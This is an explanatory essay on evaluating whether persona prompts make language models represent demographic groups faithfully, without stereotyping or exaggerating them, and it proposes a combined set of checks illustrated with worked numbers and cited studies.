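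Some of the extra coverage was irrelevant. Wang and colleagues note that answers from the random personas often included details about the persona, which raised one of the embedding measures. Mentioning George may make an answer about therapy more distinctive without making it more useful. The researchers also didn't compare these answers with people's. A star sign can widen the range of a model's answers even if it has no bearing on what real people think. The experiment therefore shows that variety doesn't require demographic labels, but it doesn't show that the alternatives represent anyone better.

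Wang and colleagues argue that an identity prompt builds in essentialism because it presents identity as the relevant difference between people. Essentialism is the belief that an identity is fixed and innate, and makes the people who share it alike. If a designer can get the same variety from personas based on behaviour, she has little reason to use identity prompts and risk making group differences seem natural and permanent.

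An identity label doesn't logically imply that a person has a fixed nature. "This user is a Black woman" may be a true and useful fact, and a model could treat it as a weak clue. The objection that labels imply a fixed nature is stronger when the label is all the model receives, because every difference between two personas must then come from their identities. But the objection also applies to some of the alternatives, because a personality type is at least as much a claim about someone's fixed nature as an age group is.

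### The case for keeping identity

Group differences exist despite the objections to labels. Wang and colleagues distinguish questions where identity is merely relevant from questions whose answers depend on group membership, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Removing gender from that question would remove its subject. Political views can also divide along group lines, and Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics and value profiles together generally predicted ratings better than either did alone.

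Removing identity also leaves the model's default perspective in place. In the judging study by Occhipinti and colleagues, instruction-tuned models without a profile matched White raters better than Black raters by 0.047 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to moving nearly a fifth of the probability one step along the five-point rating scale. (Some of the gap reflects the number of raters per text, and it shrinks when the numbers are equal.)

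Adding a Black profile didn't help. It lowered the match with Black raters by a further 0.033 on average across the three tasks.

An example from the same paper shows how a label can hide disagreement within a group. Four women rated the offensiveness of an angry, profane comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. Two thought it was not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B received the profile of a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top two ratings. The model's confidence was misplaced for at least half of these women, though four are too few to establish what women in general think.

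The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of identity. An evaluator can record human raters' identities to check whether a system serves each group equally well. Sorensen and colleagues support collecting demographics for this purpose, even though they prefer other ways to describe individuals. The default bias towards White raters is a strong reason to keep such records, but a much weaker reason to put "Black" in a prompt and rely on the model to predict a person's views from it.

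Sorensen and colleagues add a moral reason to prefer values over identity. People don't choose their race or country of birth, but they can endorse or reject a value, so it may be fairer to represent them by what they endorse. The distinction isn't always clear, because people can leave a religion, and their upbringing influences their values. Still, a user can reasonably object if a model bases its answer on a fact about her that she never offered as a reason.

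### Does an accurate average justify a claim about one person?

Defenders of identity labels can reply that group-level inference is often accurate, and they are right about forecasting. If 60% of group A say yes, a forecast of 60% for an unknown member is better than a forecast of 50%, which ignores information about the group.

But the information is often very weak, because an average difference between groups can be real and still be nearly useless for describing one member. On offensiveness, Black raters in Occhipinti and colleagues' data averaged 0.070 higher than White raters on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose individual ratings of the same comment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. Someone who used race to guess which of two randomly chosen raters, one Black and one White, found the comment more offensive would then be right about 57% of the time. Orlikowski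 and colleagues, using the same collection of data, found almost no benefit from demographics for predicting unfamiliar people.

What a person has said about a related issue can easily outweigh her group. Suppose a member of group A opposed a similar policy last year. Among people who favour the new policy, 20% opposed the earlier one, and among people who are against the new policy, 80% did. The odds that she says yes are

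(60 / 40) × (20 / 80) = 0.375

which is a probability of about 27%. For a member of group B with the same history, it is about 14%. The earlier answer lowers the forecast for A by 33 points, while belonging to A instead of B changes it by only 13. A model that sees both facts and still answers "yes" because she belongs to A has made a statistical error as well as a social one. The experiments on stated identities suggest that some models do give labels too much weight in this way.

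Accuracy also doesn't settle which average to use. The nurse belongs to group A, but she is also a churchgoer, a retired health worker and a resident of her town. Perhaps 60% of A say yes but only 35% of retired health workers do. Both figures can be accurate, yet they give opposite guesses about her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Combining the categories helps until too few people fit the description to give a reliable average. At that point, the demographic profile also starts to identify individuals.

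How the forecast is used matters too. A pollster who wants group A's total support can apply 60% to every member, because the errors in both directions cancel out. They don't cancel out when a judge scores answers on behalf of one person, such as the nurse. If the judge assumes each member says yes, it marks the wrong answer as right for the four in ten who disagree, even if the 60% figure is correct.

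An accurate figure for a group's opinions justifies an uncertain forecast of one member's opinion when nothing more specific is available, but it doesn't justify presenting the majority's opinion as hers. The figure becomes less relevant with each thing she says about the question, and if she is available to answer, the evaluator can ask her.

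## Testing steerability without rewarding stereotype

A persona prompt can change a model's answers a great deal without making them any more like the answers of the people it names. In their October 2026 review of pluralistic alignment, Wu and Bodhwani put the principle as "Movement Is Not Fidelity" and give a formula that separates the two:

Δ = D(default, reference) − D(steered, reference)

The default is the distribution of the model's answers without the persona, and the steered distribution is that of its answers with the persona. The reference is the distribution of answers among real members of the group. D measures the distance between two distributions, and a positive Δ means that the persona moved the model's answers towards the group's. A common choice of D is total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the gap in percentage points between the two shares answering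 yes.

In group A, 60% say yes, and the model's default is 50%, so it starts 10 points off. Steering it to 60% closes that gap, a gain of 10 points. Steering it to 90% leaves it 30 points off, a loss of 20. A measure of movement alone would rank the 90% result higher, because the model moved 40 points to reach it and only 10 to reach 60%.

The formula is lenient about smaller overshoots. A model steered to 68% exaggerates the group's lean, but it is now 8 points off instead of 10, so it still gains 2. The formula also gives 55% and 65% the same gain, though one understates the group's lean and the other overstates it. A signed ratio of actual to warranted movement tells them apart. (The ratio is an illustration and does not come from the review.)

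ratio = (steered − default) / (reference − default)

| Model says yes for group A | Movement in points | Gain in fidelity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | −10 | −1 |
| 55% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 65% | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 68% | 18 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 40 | −20 | 4 |

A ratio of 1 means the model moved exactly as far as the evidence warrants. A ratio below 1 means it moved too little, a ratio above 1 means it moved too far, and a negative ratio means it moved in the wrong direction. The ratio becomes useless when the default is already close to the group. If the default were 59% and the group's figure were 60%, steering to 62% would give a ratio of 3 for an error of two points. With many questions, an evaluator can plot actual against warranted movement and take the slope of the best-fit line through the origin, which gives little weight to questions where little movement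 was warranted.

A model can also gain fidelity without using any information about the group. Suppose its default is 80% yes, and any persona lowers that to 50%. Its fidelity rises by 10 points for group A and 30 for group B, even though it answers identically for both. Something like this may have happened with the base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested as judges. The evaluator can guard against this by measuring the default with a neutral persona, such as "an adult taking part in this survey". With that persona, the model would also answer 50%, and both gains would fall to zero.

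A small distance can also hide a missing opinion. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction is only 10 points off, but it leaves out the answer that one in ten members chose.

### Questions on which the groups agree

Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, where a persona should leave the answers largely unchanged. Suppose 70% of group A and 70% of group B want the library to open on Sundays, and the model also says yes 70% of the time without a persona. If it says yes 90% of the time as a member of A and 50% as a member of B, its answers show a 40-point gap that doesn't exist between the real groups.

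Benchmark designers tend to pick divisive questions. Törnberg and Schimmel, for example, chose the most divisive ones, which suited their purpose but left out most of the questions where a model could produce a false split. Evidence from marketing surveys and inkblots suggests that models do produce such splits.

If the default answer is wrong, moving away from it may be justified even on these questions. The answers for both personas should then move together, so the gap between them is a safer measure than their distance from the default.

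Finding suitable questions takes a lot of data, because a small survey can easily miss a real difference between groups. With 100 people per group and opinion fairly evenly split, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 14 points either way. A survey that found identical splits in the two groups would need roughly 770 people in each to rule out a real gap of more than 5 points.

A model that ignores personas altogether passes this check perfectly, so the check is only informative alongside questions on which the groups do differ.

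### Rewording the persona

An improvement should also persist under a reasonable paraphrase of the persona. Wu and Bodhwani ask for this because one word in a prompt may affect the answers more than the perspective it is meant to convey. They report no experiment on it, but Lutz and colleagues' results with names and interview-style prompts show that wording can matter.

Suppose an evaluator uses four wordings to describe group A. One model answers yes 58%, 61%, 60% and 61% of the time, and another answers yes 40%, 55%, 65% and 80% of the time. Both average 60%, so pooling the answers would give both models a perfect score. If the evaluator scores each wording separately, the first model gains 9 points on average and the second loses 2.5.

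The rewordings have to describe the same people. "Conservative" and "Republican" don't, since many conservatives don't belong to the party, so a model that answers differently for the two may be right. "You are a conservative" and "You describe your politics as conservative" are much closer. Consistency alone proves little, because a model can exaggerate a group's views under every wording, for example by answering yes 90% of the time when far fewer people in the group would.

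### People with an untypical view

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested language models on personas whose views don't fit their label, such as a liberal who favours more military spending. Such people are common. In one Pew survey, 44.5% of those who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

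Each persona combined a view from Pew's surveys with one of six labels: liberal, conservative, Black, White, male or female. The models wrote statements that such a person would agree with but others might not. GPT-4 then classified each statement by which of two opposing views it supported, and its classifications closely matched those of crowd workers on a sample of 1,200 statements. The table shows how often the statements supported the view in the prompt, averaged over seven models.

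| Subject | View with no label | View typical of the label | View untypical of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The models were on average 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards the untypical personas. Compared with the column with no label, a label that fitted the view made almost no difference to the score, while one that didn't fit lowered it. The gap therefore seems to come partly from the label pulling the models away from what the prompt told them about the person.

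Some of those failures may have been reasonable answers. In one example, the persona was a conservative who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the model wrote a statement in favour of enforcing immigration law. That counted as a failure, but the original survey asked which policy should have priority, and someone can want both. The instruction to write things that others might disagree with may also have made the statements more partisan.

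All seven models were GPT-3.5 or versions of Llama 2, so the figures are out of date, and the 9.7 points can't be treated as a property of current systems. The method is still useful, partly because it needs little survey data. The prompt states the person's view, so the evaluator knows what the model should express without estimating what the group thinks.

Liu and colleagues also found that the most steerable model, GPT-3.5, produced the least varied statements. It scored 0.19 on a measure of how much the statements for one persona differed in meaning, compared with 0.54 for the most varied model. An evaluator who looked only at steerability would have picked the model with the narrowest portrayal of each persona.

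### Changes nobody asked for

A persona may also change aspects of a model's output that are unrelated to the person's perspective. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured such side effects in a simpler task, where a model rewrites a text as instructed. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculated the scores with fixed formulas, which avoided errors from a model judge.

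Suppose a user wants a text that is 0.4 harder to read and exactly as formal as before. The model makes it 0.3 harder and also 0.3 more formal. Chang and colleagues divide the error in the requested direction by the requested movement and call the result miscalibration. Here it is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. They then divide the unrequested movement by the total movement, which gives the size of the side effect:

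0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71

Miscalibration, a related measure that has been tested, is the distance from 1 of the ratio in the 60/40 example. Steering group A to 90% gives a miscalibration of 3. The measure doesn't show whether a model went too far or not far enough.

Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved, and even the best model had a median of 0.72. When asked for a harder text, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal as well, and it made larger errors when a request went against that association, such as a request for a harder but less formal text. This resembles stereotyping in that the model treated two features that often occur together as though they always did, although these were features of texts, not people.

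A model can avoid side effects by returning the source text unchanged. The smaller Llama 3.1 did this in 13% of cases in a version of the test with only difficulty and formality. Chang and colleagues also trained copies of this model on different targets.

| Training target | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Low side effects only | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Low miscalibration only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
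| Low total error | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Training on either measure alone made the other worse. That is a good reason to measure both, in persona tests as well as rewriting.

To apply this to personas, an evaluator needs tasks that the persona should not affect, such as doing a sum, giving a date or following an instruction to write eight sentences. Ji and colleagues found that professional roles made models much worse at following instructions like the last one. Formality would be a poor choice without human data, because members of a group may write more formally than other people. Counting every change in style as a side effect would then penalise an accurate portrayal.

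### Recognising a perspective and expressing it

A model that fails to take a perspective may be unable to identify the answer the perspective calls for, or it may be able to identify that answer but give a different one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call these "can't" and "won't" failures.

The test uses 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension. In one, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, depending on how comfortable she is with uncertainty. The steering prompt describes one end of the dimension and tells the model to answer accordingly. The recognition prompt gives the same description but asks only which action expresses it. A dilemma counts as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model chooses the matching action for both ends.

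Dierking and colleagues then trained models to favour one end. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 on dilemmas left out of this training.

| Stage | Chooses trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition questions | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The 50% is a product of the design, because they trained one copy towards each end and averaged the results.)

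Most steering failures occurred on dilemmas where the model also failed at recognition, which suggests that it was unable to follow the perspective rather than unwilling. The recovery in the last row fits that reading, since training the model to recognise both perspectives restored its ability to follow them and mostly left its default unchanged. But the steering and recognition prompts have similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have transferred its training on the recognition prompts to the steering prompts.

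"Can't" may also be too strong, because the model could still argue for a view that it rarely picked from a list. Late in the one-sided training, it chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. But when it was told to take the other side in free writing, its answers still leaned toward that side, averaging 4.89 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side.

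A smaller experiment used political questions from Pew on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. Before any extra training, the model recognised both groups' positions on only 13% of the questions but was steerable on 46%, so it didn't need to recognise both positions to be steerable. Guessing separately for each group would succeed 25% of the time, which suggests that the model often picked the same answer for both. Because the test treats each group's majority position as the right answer, it can help diagnose failures but doesn't measure fidelity.

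To adapt the idea to the 60/40 question, an evaluator could ask the model, with no persona, what percentage of group A would say yes. If the model estimates 60% but says yes 90% of the time when playing a member of A, it has the right figure but exaggerates in the role. If it also estimates 90%, it is wrong about the group. Small discrepancies mean little because a model's stated percentages, its option probabilities and its sampled answers are different measurements, as Wu and Bodhwani warn. Asking for an estimate can even bring out a stereotype that the role does not, as happened when GPT-4o mini predicted what Republicans and Democrats would see in an inkblot.

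### The checks as one procedure

A model can pass any one of these checks for a bad reason, so an evaluator should run them together. The evaluator first writes down the group, the survey that represents it and the claim under test, for example that a certain prompt makes the model answer policy questions as members of group A do. The model then answers each question with a neutral persona and with the group's persona.

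| Check | Data it needs | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in fidelity and movement ratio where groups differ | Survey answers from each group, and the model's answers with a neutral persona | Ignoring the persona, exaggerating the group or moving the wrong way |
| Gap between personas where groups agree | Large samples from both groups | Invented differences |
| The same scores under several wordings | Paraphrases that describe the same people | Reacting to a word instead of the perspective |
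| Personas with an untypical view | A stated view, and evidence that it is uncommon in the group | Letting the label override the person |
| Tasks the persona should not affect | Sums, facts and instructions that a program can check | Side effects |
| The model's own estimate of the group's split | The same survey answers | A wrong belief about the group, as opposed to exaggeration in the role |

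Other measures fit into the same procedure. If the evaluator has individual answers, a proper scoring rule such as log loss can supplement the distance in points. When there are many groups, Cultural Divergence Preservation or the stereotyping index can summarise the gaps. For free text, the evaluator has to use group members' own writing as the reference and have raters from the group judge whether an answer sounds like an outsider's.

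The evaluator also needs to know what score a faithful model would get, because even that score won't be perfect. If the reference for group A comes from 100 people, the survey figure will typically miss the true 60% by about 4 points. A model that says yes exactly 60% of the time would then gain about 6 points on average instead of 10. Comparing the survey with a second sample of real people, as Bang and colleagues did, shows how much of a model's error comes from noise in the survey.

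### Four imagined models

The next table shows the procedure applied to four invented models. The inert model ignores personas. The flattening model answers yes for every group persona, so it gives all members of both groups the same opinion. The caricaturing model exaggerates each group's lean, and the faithful model follows the evidence. In the row on untypical views, the persona is a member of group A who opposes the policy.

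| Check | Inert | Flattening | Caricaturing | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes for A / B (people: 60% / 40%) | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% |
| Movement for A, in points | 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Gain in fidelity for A, in points | 0 | −30 | −20 | 10 |
| Ratio for A / B | 0 / 0 | 5 / −5 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 |
| Says yes for A / B where groups agree (people: 70% / 70%) | 70% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 50% | 70% / 70% |
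| Range across four wordings, in points | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Expresses the untypical view | 50% | 0% | 30% | 95% |
| Change in arithmetic accuracy, in points | 0 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Own estimate of yes in group A | 60% | 60% | 88% | 60% |

If we rank the models by movement alone, the flattening model comes first and the faithful one third. Ranking by the gain in fidelity puts the faithful model first, but an evaluator who tested only group A would struggle to tell the flattening and caricaturing models apart, since their ratios are 5 and 4. Testing group B shows the difference, because there the caricaturing model moves too far in the right direction while the flattening model moves in the wrong one.

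On the question where the groups agree, the flattening model correctly shows no gap between its personas. However, its answers are still 30 points from what either group thinks. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would miss this error.

The inert model does well on every check that rewards leaving answers unchanged. It invents no differences, gives the same answers when the wording changes, has no side effects and even gets group A's split right. If the evaluator counted passes, the model would come second with four out of six, though it is useless for representing anybody. The evaluator should therefore keep the results separate and not let passes on other checks offset a failure to gain fidelity where groups differ.

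A developer could use the last row to decide what to try next. The inert model has the right figure for group A, so a different prompt might get it to use that figure. The caricaturing model is wrong about the group, and telling it to play the role more subtly would not correct the error.

### Small groups, old surveys and training for the test

The people most at risk of stereotyping often have no usable survey data to test a model against. In a sample of 5,000, a group that makes up 2% of the population contributes about 100 people, and perhaps ten of them are women over 65. Even with 30 respondents, if 60% said yes, the 95% interval would run from about 42% to 78%, which includes both the default of 50% and an overshoot to 68%. Results for larger categories don't fill the gap, because a model can do well on age and on gender separately and still misrepresent older women.

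Statisticians can make a small group's estimate more stable by using data from similar groups, a method called partial pooling. Wu and Bodhwani accept this if the evaluator states the assumptions. But pooling pulls the estimate towards those of the similar groups, so a model that captured something distinctive about the small group could score lower for it.

Some checks need little or no survey data. An evaluator can give the persona each of two opposing views in turn and see whether the model expresses both equally well, without needing to know which view is atypical. The evaluator can also reword the persona and look for side effects. These tests can expose a model that fails a small group, but passing them does not show that the model represents the group accurately, which would require surveying more of its members.

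Surveys also go out of date. If support in group A has fallen from 60% to 45% since the survey, a model that reflects current opinion scores lower than one that reflects the old figure. The old figure may be in the model's training data, since pollsters publish their results. Reciting it is fine if the user wants to know what that poll found, but it is poor evidence that the model could represent the group on a question pollsters haven't asked yet.

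Using several benchmarks may not help, because their questions often come from the same source. Santurkar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Törnberg and Schimmel, and Dierking and colleagues all took at least some of their questions from Pew. A model that had memorised Pew's results could do well on many of these tests.

A better approach is to run a new survey that mixes old questions with new ones. If the model does well on the old questions and badly on the new ones, it may have memorised the old results. The new questions might also be harder, so the most useful questions are old ones on which opinion has changed. A model that still gives the old figure for those is probably repeating its training data.

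The third problem is that developers can train for a published test. The combined procedure makes this harder because learning to ignore personas improves a model's score where groups agree but lowers it where they differ, and learning to exaggerate differences does the reverse. To do well on both, a model has to distinguish the questions that divide the groups from those that don't, either by learning what the groups think or by memorising the list of questions.

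Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. An evaluator could publish the method and past questions while holding back the current set, but would have to pay for new survey data for each new set.

Training on survey answers is fair if the improvement carries over to subjects and groups the developer left out. Dierking and colleagues kept every dilemma about work and family out of training, and training on recognition still raised steerability to 94% on work and 93% on family. When the model answered in its own words instead of choosing between two options, it followed the requested side slightly better than before any training, although about 13% of its answers were invalid and weren't counted. Each model was still tested on the cultural dimension it had trained on, so the results show transfer to new subjects and to free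 writing, but not to other values.
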